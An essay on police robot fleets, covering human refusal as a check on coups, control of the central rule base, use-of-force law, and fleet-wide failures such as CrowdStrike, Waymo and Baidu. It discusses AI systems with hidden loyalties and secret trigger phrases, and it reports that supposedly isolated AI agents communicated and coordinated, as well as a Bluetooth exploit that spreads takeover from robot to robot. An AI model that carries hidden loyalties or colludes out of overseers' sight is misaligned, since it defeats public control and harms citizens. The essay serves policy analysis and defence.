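In 1938 Switzerland closed its border to refugees, most of them Jews escaping Nazi rule. Paul Grüninger, the police commander in the canton of St Gallen, let people in anyway and had documents backdated to show that they had arrived before the closure. He saved hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. The authorities dismissed him and a court convicted him, and Swiss courts cleared his name only in 1995, more than twenty years after his death. A robot at the same border would have recorded the true date of every arrival. Accurate records are one of the main attractions of a robot fleet, but in this case they would have led to people being sent back and killed.

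Refusals can also decide who governs. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government. They wanted Alpha, an elite KGB unit, to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the opposition. Members of the unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, and Xu went to prison.

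Human refusal is therefore an unreliable protection. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a worse failure, by a German reserve police battalion in occupied Poland. In July 1942 its commander told about 500 men to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel able to do it. About a dozen stepped forward at first. More dropped out once the shooting began, but most of the men took part.

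In some situations, robots might refuse more reliably than people. If the central rule base forbids hitting a person in handcuffs, a sergeant can't pressure a robot into doing it, and no robot will join in out of loyalty to its colleagues. This protects against abuse by people who have to work within the rule base, but not by anyone who can edit it.

Suppose a president has lost an election and wants to stop parliament from meeting. With human police, the president has to find commanders who will give the order and hundreds of officers who will block the doors, and any of them might refuse, delay or call a journalist. With a robot fleet, somebody adds parliament's address to a list of closed areas, and every robot in the city then turns members away as it would turn people away from any other closed area.

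### Who controls the central rule base

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, and that AI could remove this need by replacing soldiers and officials. It considers AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with loyalties hidden by their makers, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful systems. These scenarios involve more advanced AI than a traffic robot needs, but a fleet of robots that can detain people would already replace some of the workers whose cooperation a coup requires.

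The report proposes that AI systems in government refuse to help anyone break the law, that independent experts inspect them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group control too much of their power. All three proposals could apply to a fleet of police robots, but each has a weakness.

A fleet could check orders against the constitution before carrying them out. A blatantly unconstitutional order, such as one to detain the members of a supreme court, would be easy to block. However, most people who seize power claim to be acting lawfully, and they may have an emergency decree or a friendly judge to back them. The robots get their answer about what the law is from a central rule base, so the check would have to be in a separate part of the system that the people who edit the rules could not change. Engineers would then have trouble correcting the check if it blocked a lawful order by mistake.

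Inspectors could look for hidden instructions, such as code that makes the robots obey one person after receiving a particular phrase. They have a reasonable chance of finding these in ordinary code if they can read all of it and confirm that the robots run the version they read. A large language model has no lines of code that state whom the robots should obey, and testing would reveal a secret trigger phrase only if a tester happened to try that phrase.

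A city could require several people, such as a judge, a police chief and a member of the opposition, to approve any change to the rule base, each with their own digital key. Each keyholder could refuse, as officers in a human force can, but this is only a small resemblance, because a president would have to replace or frighten only three people instead of hundreds. The city would also face pressure to let one person act alone in emergencies, such as a gas leak or a terrorist attack, and people carrying out a coup would see it as an emergency.

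If every new power had to be published 30 days before it took effect, journalists and courts would have time to read it and react. The delay could apply only to rules that give the robots more power over people, so that a road closure could take effect at once. Someone would still have to classify each change, and an order to close the road outside parliament could avoid the delay by being classified as a road closure, even though it would restrict access to parliament.

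Splitting the robots among several authorities would also help. If the city, the courts and parliament each controlled their own machines, no single edit could direct them all. The separate fleets would cost more and might apply different rules on neighbouring streets, which would reduce the consistency that makes a fleet attractive. National governments also tend to take command of local forces in a crisis.

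The simplest safeguard is to let only human officers do the jobs in which a refusal matters most, such as guarding parliament, policing protests and detaining people. A city would need to keep enough officers for this work and fund their training. If robots had already taken over traffic, patrols and parking, the council would have a reason to cut the number of remaining officers every time it set a budget.

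## When a machine decides to use force

When robots try to detain people, some will push past, run or fight, and the software must decide whether to hurt them. The legal tests for that decision are standards rather than fixed rules.

### What the law requires

The main international text is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which is guidance for governments, not a treaty. Human rights lawyers draw three tests from it. Force must be necessary, meaning that other methods have failed or have no prospect of working. It must be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and to the lawful aim. Lethal force must be a last resort, so police may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Before firing, officers should normally identify themselves, give a warning and allow time for the person to respond. Afterwards, they must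 get medical help to anyone they injured.

American courts apply a looser test from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, went into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers handcuffed him and dismissed his explanation, and he ended up with a broken foot. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the officers had broken the law, and told the lower courts to ask whether the force was "objectively reasonable" to an officer on the scene, without hindsight. The factors include the seriousness of the suspected crime, any immediate threat to the officers or others, and whether the person is resisting or fleeing. The officer does not have to choose the least harmful option, and an honest mistake can still be reasonable.

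The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the test in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). An officer near Houston had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, the officer jumped onto the car's doorsill. He fired two seconds later, then fired again, and killed Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when the officer was clinging to a moving car. The Supreme Court unanimously held that judges must also consider all relevant earlier events, which can make the same movement look more or less threatening. It did not decide how to treat an officer who creates the danger himself.

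The approach the court rejected would have been the easiest to program. A robot that fires whenever somebody points a weapon needs only the last few frames of video. Under *Barnes*, it would have to keep track of the whole encounter and weigh it without a formula. Software has an advantage because it can record everything it sees and hears. But courts judge force by the facts known to the officer at the time, and it's unclear what counts as known to a networked robot. If a man's sister told the emergency operator that he is deaf, and the recording is on the server, a court would have to decide whether the robot in front of him "knew" it.

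### A man in a car park

At 11 p.m. a caller reports a man with a knife behind a supermarket. A robot enforcer armed with a stun gun arrives and finds a man standing still in poor light, holding a dark object about 15 centimetres long. It tells him twice to put the object down, but he doesn't react. The only other person in sight is a woman at a bus stop 30 metres from him.

| Legal question | What the robot must work out |
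|---|---|
| Is force necessary? | Whether the object is a weapon, whether he intends to use it, and whom he could reach |
| Is it proportionate? | How badly a shock and a fall onto concrete could injure him, compared with the harm he threatens |
| Have other methods failed? | Whether he heard and understood, and whether a light, a written message or another language might work |
| Is it objectively reasonable? | What the call, his behaviour and any other known facts suggest when taken together |

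His silence proves little, because he may be deaf or frightened, or may not realise that the machine is talking to him. He may be having a diabetic emergency, as Graham was, and the object could be an insulin pen.

The robot doesn't need to settle any of this while the man stands still. He would take about 21 seconds to walk to the bus stop, or five seconds if he ran at 6 metres a second. The robot can move between him and the woman, tell her to leave and call an officer. Shocking him now would fail the UN tests, because the robot has barely tried anything else. An American court might be more lenient with a human officer who stood within arm's reach of him and feared being stabbed, but that justification doesn't apply to the robot.

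Then he runs towards the bus stop with his arm raised. Force may now be lawful to protect the woman, and the robot has less than five seconds to decide whether to use it. The law doesn't specify how sure it must be as a percentage, so somebody has to choose a threshold in advance. Suppose the robot fires only when it is at least 90 per cent sure that a person is holding a knife, and its estimates are accurate on average. Up to one in ten of the people it shocks will be holding something else. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent would reduce this to at most one in a hundred, but the robot would also fail to intervene in more real stabbings. Even if the object is a knife, the man may not intend to attack anyone, because he may be running to catch the bus. Human officers also act without certainty, but they don't all apply the same threshold.

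### Why policing is not like war

Police forces often adopt equipment that armies developed first. In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), Joh expects robots to follow this path, and notes that a federal programme already passes surplus military equipment to American police. But a robot that could fight lawfully in a war might still break the law when policing a street.

In an armed conflict, soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters because of who they are, even by ambush or when the fighters are asleep or retreating. They must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. The deaths of enemy fighters do not count as harm in that comparison. Police have no such enemy. Their job is to protect everyone present, including the suspect. They may not shoot a sleeping murderer, and they should give a warning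 before using force where they can.

Software that decides when a police robot uses force would be harder to design than the software in some existing military systems that fire without approval for each shot. Those systems mostly fire at targets such as incoming missiles, which have a recognisable speed and path. Police may not shoot people on sight because of how they look, so a robot would have to judge what each person was doing, and the same person might be dangerous one second and harmless the next.

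### A machine with nothing to fear

The best argument for police robots is that they don't need to protect themselves. Officers sometimes shoot because they fear for their lives, and American courts give them considerable leeway to do so, even when the fear was mistaken. Joh points out that a robot feels no fear or anger, so the law could allow it to use force in fewer situations than a human officer. A robot can also wait behind a locked door all night without getting tired. If the man in the car park attacks it with a knife, nobody needs to be hurt, though the city may have to replace the robot.

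Sending a robot in place of an officer has already worked in a simple form. In 2024 an armed man in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a state police robot dog three times, according to GBH's *How AI-powered robots in law enforcement could become a tool* (2024). Those bullets might otherwise have hit an officer. The potential benefit is large, since The Washington Post's database recorded roughly 1,000 or more fatal police shootings a year in the United States between 2015 and 2024. But many of these shootings involved an immediate threat to someone other than the officer, and a robot that held its fire would not have removed that threat.

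Supporters also hope that robots would reduce misconduct. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) argues that the key to reducing abuse in face-to-face encounters between police and the public is to minimise those encounters, and that robots could make policing more objective. It also warns that robots could enable new kinds of abuse. In Tech Policy Lab's *Robot Dogs Have Role in Thoughtful Policing, Co-Director Says*, the law professor Ryan Calo supports a narrower use of robots, in situations that police have specified in writing in advance, but thinks that overusing them would dehumanise police in the public's eyes.

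But the Barnstable robot was remote-controlled. An officer steering a robot from a van is also out of danger and can also wait. The restraint argument is therefore a good reason to send a machine through the door first, but a much weaker reason to let it decide whom to hurt. Supporters of autonomy can reply that radio links fail, that five seconds may be too short for an operator to understand the scene, and that a fleet needing one operator per robot would save little labour. These advantages are real, but they matter most in sudden attacks on bystanders, when the robot has the least time to find out what is happening.

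The argument also works better for an unarmed robot than for an armed one. If a robot carries a gun and won't defend itself, somebody can knock it over and take the gun. The police would then want it to use force to protect its weapon, which would bring back much of the danger the robot was meant to remove. An unarmed robot could stand in a doorway or shield a bystander with its body. Similarly, the UN principles recommend equipping police with shields and other protection because better-protected officers have less need for weapons.

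Joh considers whether a robot should be allowed to defend itself. She reasons that if the robot is only property, it should not, because the law values life over property. But she leaves the question open, because some people already want to punish cruelty to robots, and she raises the possibility of proportionate, non-lethal self-defence. A fleet's owner would also have a financial reason to want its robots to protect themselves. Even so, it would be hard to justify shocking a teenager for kicking a machine that the city can repair.

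Stun guns can kill. Joh cites at least 48 deaths in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers, the best-known brand. In some, officers used the Taser improperly, and in others the person had a medical weakness that the officers didn't know about. A city that allows its robots to use only "less-lethal" weapons should therefore expect them to kill someone eventually.

### Judgement and dignity

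In 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN Human Rights Council's investigator on unlawful killings, warned the council about autonomous weapons. He argued that robots are good with quantities but have little ability to make the qualitative judgements that decisions about human life often require. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, applies his argument to policing in detail. It covers weapons that select a target and apply force based on sensor readings, without a human approving the attack.

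On necessity, the report argues that machines can miss a tone of voice or facial expression that would show whether a threat is real. People may also behave differently in front of a machine. The man in the car park might freeze, or back away with his hands moving, because he doesn't know what he is supposed to do, and the robot's software might classify his fear as aggression. On proportionality, the report says that police use judgement to weigh a suspect's mental state, background and demands as the situation changes. It accepts that a robot would not act out of anger, but says the robot would also lack most people's reluctance to hurt another person. The report also says a robot is unlikely to be able to talk someone out of violence as an officer can.

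An officer's reluctance to harm people is unreliable, as the Józefów massacre showed. Some of the other claims are predictions about technology and may not last. Language models can already hold long conversations in many languages without losing patience, so the claim about negotiation is weaker than it was a few years ago. But calming an armed man who thinks the robot is there to kill him is harder than holding a conversation. Before relying on a robot for this, a police force would need evidence from people in real distress, which would be difficult to collect safely.

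Protests are a harder case because the robot has to judge many people at once. Human Rights Watch notes that a crowd can block traffic, and people in it can push and shove, without the assembly becoming violent. Peaceful marchers may carry mock weapons or wear gas masks, and a few violent people do not take away everyone else's right to be there. Under the UN principles, police must avoid force against an unlawful but non-violent assembly where they can, and otherwise keep it to a minimum. A robot that treats the crowd as a single target would violate these principles even if it correctly identified the one person throwing stones.

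Armed robots could also suppress protests without hurting anyone. The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted in the report, argues that the threat of automated violence could keep a tyrant in power much as fear of soldiers does now. The UN principles protect officers from punishment if they refuse an unlawful order to use force, but that protection is useless if the order goes to a robot that cannot refuse.

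Human Rights Watch argues that letting a machine decide to kill reduces the person to data, because a machine is not alive and cannot understand the value of a life. This argument from dignity would apply even to a robot that never misread a scene.

An obvious objection to the dignity argument is that human officers sometimes violate rights egregiously, as the report concedes. If robots killed half as many innocent people as officers do, rejecting them on grounds of dignity would mean accepting the additional deaths, and it's hard to see how it helps a victim that a frightened human fired the shot. A defender of Heyns's position could answer that a state should not kill anyone unless some person has considered that particular life and can be held to account for taking it. That is a serious reason to keep a human in the decision to kill, but a much weaker objection to a robot that blocks a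 doorway for a minute until an officer arrives.

### Robots that police have armed

In the best-known precedents, people made the decision to use force. In Dallas in July 2016, police were in a standoff with Micah Johnson, who had killed five officers. They attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him and set off the charge. Joh calls this the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. The robot could not make decisions, so legally the officers killed Johnson with an unusual weapon. The case shows how quickly police can arm a robot designed for something else.

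San Francisco debated in advance whether its police could use robots to kill. A California law requires local police to get approval for their military-style equipment, and the city's police proposed a policy that allowed robots to be used for deadly force. On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved it by eight votes to three. Police said they had no plans to fit robots with guns but might use them to deliver explosives in extreme cases. The board had added a requirement that one of a few senior officers authorise any such use, so the decision would have stayed with a human. After public protests, the board reversed its approval a week later and sent the question back to a committee.

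In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a remote-operated Taser drone for schools. Its ethics board had voted against a limited police trial of the drone. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned over the announcement, and Axon paused the project within days. Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, has since promoted drones that remote pilots can fly at a school attacker and use to release pepper spray.

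Other police robots have split the work between software and a person. Joh describes AnBot, a Chinese robot that could patrol by itself but needed a remote operator's command to grab someone or use its electric riot-control device. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi. Less-lethal drones like these are more likely to make robot force routine than another case like Dallas, because police can use them at ordinary protests and not only in rare sieges. Isaacs and colleagues argue that police will have to rethink their rules on force systematically when robots are equipped to use it.

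### The law on arming them

The United States appears to have no national law specifically for armed police robots. The constitutional limits on force still apply to officers who use them. A 2018 federal law bans flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the aviation regulator permits it, and some states have their own restrictions. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but did not ban stun guns or tear gas. Drone laws generally don't cover robots that walk or roll.

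Joh warned that American police would acquire robots first and write the rules later, as many departments did with body cameras. She proposed that the federal government pay for police robots only if departments accept conditions, such as not enabling deadly force without specific guidelines. She also supported a ban on robots that decide for themselves to use force, at least until there are policies on control, security and accountability.

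She pointed out that the military's own restraint was a policy that could change. In March 2016 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, said the military would not let a machine make a lethal decision. A Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The memo does not apply to police, but it could lead to weapons that manufacturers later offer to them.

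Most UN negotiation on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms used in war. A group of government experts is working on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons and is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Privacy International (2026) urged the group in March to include data protection from design to use. The General Assembly held separate talks in May 2025, open to all UN members, and at least two dozen states outside the convention attended, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). At least 129 countries support negotiating a binding treaty.

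An agreement under the convention might not affect police. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. States could give a new protocol a wider scope, but their discussions have focused on the law of war. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also covers peacetime policing and bans autonomous weapons that target people. Its definition of such weapons refers to force in general, so the ban would presumably cover a robot with a stun gun as well as one with a rifle.

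In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly if those weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. This is the clearest statement on autonomous weapons in policing. The committee's interpretations carry authority, but it can't force governments to follow them.

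## How one fault reaches every unit

A police chief can suspend an officer who uses too much force, but suspending one robot does little if the whole fleet uses the same badly chosen threshold for deciding that somebody has a knife. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several units fail at once because of the same defect, input or attacker.

### What the robots share

A fault can spread through anything the robots have in common, as in these invented examples:

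| What the robots share | Example of a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central rule base | An editor leaves out the exemption for ambulances | Every robot fines ambulance drivers |
| Recognition model | The model mistakes folded umbrellas for rifles | Robots across the city stop people on wet days |
| Map | A legal parking bay is missing | Every robot that passes reports the cars in it |
| Update channel | The server sends out a damaged file | Every robot that loads the file crashes |
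| Login keys | Someone steals a key that opens every robot | The thief can command any of them |
| Messages between units | One robot wrongly reports a gunman | Nearby robots surround the same innocent person |

Some of these faults would be harder to notice than others. A damaged file could stop the whole fleet within minutes. A missing ambulance exemption would have no effect until an ambulance came past, and people might take weeks to connect complaints from different districts. The umbrella fault would depend on the weather, so most of the wrongful stops would happen in the same few hours, when officers would struggle to check them all.

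Messages between robots can be useful, for example when one robot asks the others to look for a missing child. But if ten robots repeat a report of a gunman that came from a single camera, an officer may think that ten cameras saw him. Each message should therefore identify the robot that made the original observation. A city also cannot assume that robots will stay separate just because their designers meant them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated and coordinated with one another.

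### How often a whole fleet would fail

Safety engineers use a formula called the beta-factor model to estimate how often supposedly separate units fail together. Karl Fleming introduced it in 1975 for nuclear reactors, whose backup systems are useless if they fail at the same time as the main ones. The model assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures affects all the units at once, and that the rest affects only that unit.

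Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day.

Expected faulty robots per day = 1,000 × (1 − β) × 0.001 + 1,000 × β × 0.001 = 1

The fleet averages one faulty robot a day whatever the value of β. But the chance that the whole fleet fails on a given day is β × 0.001, so the average time between such failures is 1,000 ÷ β days.

| β | Average single failures per day | The whole fleet fails about once in |
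|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | practically never |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 274 years |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 27 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 years |
| 1 | 0 | 2.7 years |

When β is 0, more than ten robots would fail on the same day less than once in 250,000 years. When β is 1, the fleet runs without a failure for an average of 2.7 years, and then all 1,000 robots fail together.

This makes a trial misleading. If a city tested a fleet for a year and β were 1, it would have a 69 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If β were 0.1, the city would see plenty of single failures and learn how to fix them, but it would have a 96 per cent chance of not seeing a failure that stops the whole fleet.

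For duplicated hardware, engineers often use values between about 1 and 10 per cent for β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. Flat tyres and worn motors would mostly affect one robot at a time. But every robot has an identical copy of a software fault, so β for software faults is probably close to 100 per cent if all the robots meet the conditions that trigger the fault.

The model is crude because a real fault often affects only some of the units. It also assumes the risk is the same every day, but software often fails just after somebody changes it. If a city sent its fleet 100 rule changes a day and one change in 100,000 contained a fault that stopped every robot, these faults alone would stop the fleet about once every 2.7 years.

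A thousand failures in one morning do more harm than one failure a day for 1,000 days. If a repair takes an hour, one technician can handle one broken robot a day, but ten technicians working eight hours a day would need almost two weeks to repair all 1,000.

### The CrowdStrike update

In the largest recent example of one fault reaching many machines, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update on 19 July 2024 that crashed office computers running Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

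The update was a data file describing possible signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file's format had 21 fields, but the program that used it supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to look for the missing value. The new file required something specific there, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and the computer crashed. An automatic check had passed the file because the check assumed that there would be 21 values.

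CrowdStrike released new program code in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that data files of this kind did not go through the same stages, because the company used them to respond quickly to new threats. The company also had more confidence in the new instructions because four earlier sets of the same type had worked.

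A change to a fleet's central rule base would also be data. A city might test its robots' software for months but send out a new parking rule in an afternoon, especially if the council wanted it in force by the weekend. Even many successful rule changes would not show that the next one was safe if none of them had used the faulty part of the software.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that staff had to apply the company's workaround to each computer by hand unless they could automate it. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 per cent of the affected software was back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, ten days after the crash. Recovery was practically complete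 by then, since the figure normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

Robotaxis show how machines with shared software can fail on public streets. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a surge in these requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

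According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), Waymo told the state regulator that its 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, and that the car eventually drove on in 96 per cent of these cases. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Waymo declined to tell city officials how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

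One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A city employee spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, mostly on hold. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move another of the cars before more fire engines could get through. SFMTA cautions that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but it also thinks its records missed many incidents.

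Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Each car's request for help was reasonable on its own, but all the cars depended on the same remote staff, and Waymo had introduced the practice when it had fewer cars. If 20 operators each answer one request every two minutes, they can handle 600 an hour. If 900 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 300 an hour, however well each car behaves.

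The stopped cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Robots crowded around one incident could have the same problem. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., but this did not clear the streets quickly, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

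On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road in the Chinese city of Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions and some passengers stuck on an expressway, although police said nobody was injured. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes passengers stranded for hours.

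Police suspected a system failure. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a communication or software problem had triggered the cars' "safe stop", and that the designers of that feature may not have allowed for so many cars stopping at once. When a car's software fails, stopping is usually safer than driving on, but a hundred stopped cars can block a city's main roads.

Recovery took much longer than clearing the road. Four weeks later, Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed a report that Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was suspended during the investigation and that China had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences to any company. Reuters could not verify the report.

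Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost the use of its whole fleet after one crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Any other Cruise car might have done the same, so the company recalled the software in all 950 of them. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

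### Faults that don't stop the machines

New York's bus-lane cameras produced thousands of wrong tickets while otherwise working normally, which made the failure less obvious than a fleet that stops moving. The cameras are mounted on buses and use software from the company Hayden AI to detect vehicles that block bus lanes and stops. The city's transit authority reported that the system covered 623 buses by June 2024 (MTA, 2024).

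Drivers may legally park in gaps in the M79 bus lane at certain times, but NBC New York reports that nobody had programmed the cameras to exclude these zones. The M79 and Bx35 routes were also still in a 60-day warning period, when even real offences should not have led to fines. OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025) attributes about 800 mistaken tickets to the programming error and another 3,000 to the warning period. Motor1 puts the number of legally parked cars ticketed at nearly 900.

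Hayden AI said the errors came from "a configuration issue" and had nothing to do with the AI, according to The Public's Radio. The software may have recognised every parked car correctly, in which case better recognition would not have prevented any of these tickets. City employees were supposed to watch each video before issuing a ticket, but they missed hundreds of the errors.

George Han, one of the legally parked drivers, first tried to fight his tickets in court. He got an apology only after he took the story to a television station. The MTA cancelled the tickets and fixed the software, but the reports don't give the exact duration of the fault. The English speed camera fault was also discovered slowly, and it too came to light through a driver.

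Waymo's more recent faults also left its cars moving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they sometimes drove into closed freeway lanes and could move when a police officer directing traffic had told them to stay stopped.

Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes both problems, based on the recall documents. Waymo recorded its cars entering closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, when it restricted where they could drive. They did so three more times on 9 November, and by 11 November the company had applied further temporary restrictions to every car. Waymo had still not finished the permanent repair on 20 November, when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual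 traffic control* reported that the company had stopped using freeways throughout the United States. None of the 11 entries caused a crash.

The hand-signal fault caused a crash in May. A car stopped correctly when an officer signalled, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. A robot enforcer could make the same mistake if an officer told it to leave someone alone and a bus then blocked its view of the officer. Every robot with that software would be liable to stop following the order.

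An inadequate repair can also reach the whole fleet. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and sent them all a software update. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and in November the company paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck in heavy rain.

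### Faults that spread from robot to robot

In all these cases, the machines shared a fault from the start or received it from their operator. An attacker might also be able to spread a fault without going through the operator. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a weakness in several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then take over other Unitree robots nearby.

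The researchers disclosed what an attacker could do, but no infection is known to have spread through a working fleet. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that some police departments use the affected models, and that Unitree acknowledged the weakness nine days after the disclosure and promised updates. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* describes newer flaws, published in August 2026, that could let an attack on one of the humanoids spread in a similar way. The researcher tested the attack on only two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far it could spread in practice.

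Patrol robots are in some ways well placed to spread malware, because they pass one another every day and could infect each other directly by short-range radio. Disconnecting the central server would not stop the spread. The operator would have to switch off the robots' radios or keep them apart, and an infected robot might not obey an order to do either.

### Would different software help?

One remedy is to run different software on different robots, so that they don't all have the same faults. This assumes that separate programmers make unrelated mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, independently but from the same specification, to decide whether radar data justified launching a missile interceptor. They then ran each program on a million test cases.

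Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 of the test cases, at least two programs failed. If their failures had been unrelated, this would have happened only about 125 times. The programmers had often gone wrong on the same difficult cases, even when they made different mistakes.

Diversity can still help. No more than eight programs failed on the same case, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. But a city is unlikely to pay for more than two or three programs, and if two of three are wrong, they outvote the third.

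Language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

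These studies are a good reason not to assume that a second supplier's model will catch the first one's errors, although they did not test police robots watching a street, where cameras and viewing angles would add some variety. A city should test both models on the same difficult scenes and count how often they fail together.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 robots run one supplier's software and half run another's, and each supplier's software fails completely once in 1,000 days. If the failures are unrelated, the city will lose half its robots about every 500 days but the whole fleet only once in about 2,700 years. The average number of faulty robots is still one a day. This is a large improvement for a city that can manage with half its robots, though the whole fleet would fail more often if the same power cut or rainstorm could make both programs fail.

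Mixed software costs more to buy, test and maintain. It could also lead robots on neighbouring streets to fine people for different things, as could splitting the robots among several authorities.

A city could reduce this problem by giving every robot the same legal rules but different recognition software. A fault in recognizing umbrellas would then not reach every robot, but a missing legal exemption for ambulances still would. The city could also install two recognition programs in each robot and allow a fine only if they agree, although an error in either program could then block a correct fine.

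### Catching a fault before it spreads

Staged rollout means sending an update to a few units first and to the rest only if those behave correctly. CrowdStrike adopted it for its data files after the crash. It works well for faults that appear quickly, such as a file that crashes every computer, but rare faults take longer to find. If new software makes each robot wrongly stop one person every 100 days on average, a trial of ten robots has only about a 10 per cent chance of showing the fault in a day and needs 30 days to reach 95 per cent. In the full fleet, the same fault would cause about ten wrongful stops every day.

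The delay is a particular problem for laws because they usually take effect everywhere on the same date. A city can't lift a cycling ban only on the ten streets with updated robots. It could instead have the robots spend a few weeks before the law changes recording what they would do under the new rules, without acting on those rules. People could then check the results. Like sending a rule in advance, this works only for planned changes.

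New York's warning period was a similar precaution, which the MTA said was meant to find this kind of error. It failed partly because the cameras did not apply the rule delaying fines. A separate system, such as the one that prints the tickets, could have blocked every fine from those routes until fines were due to start there.

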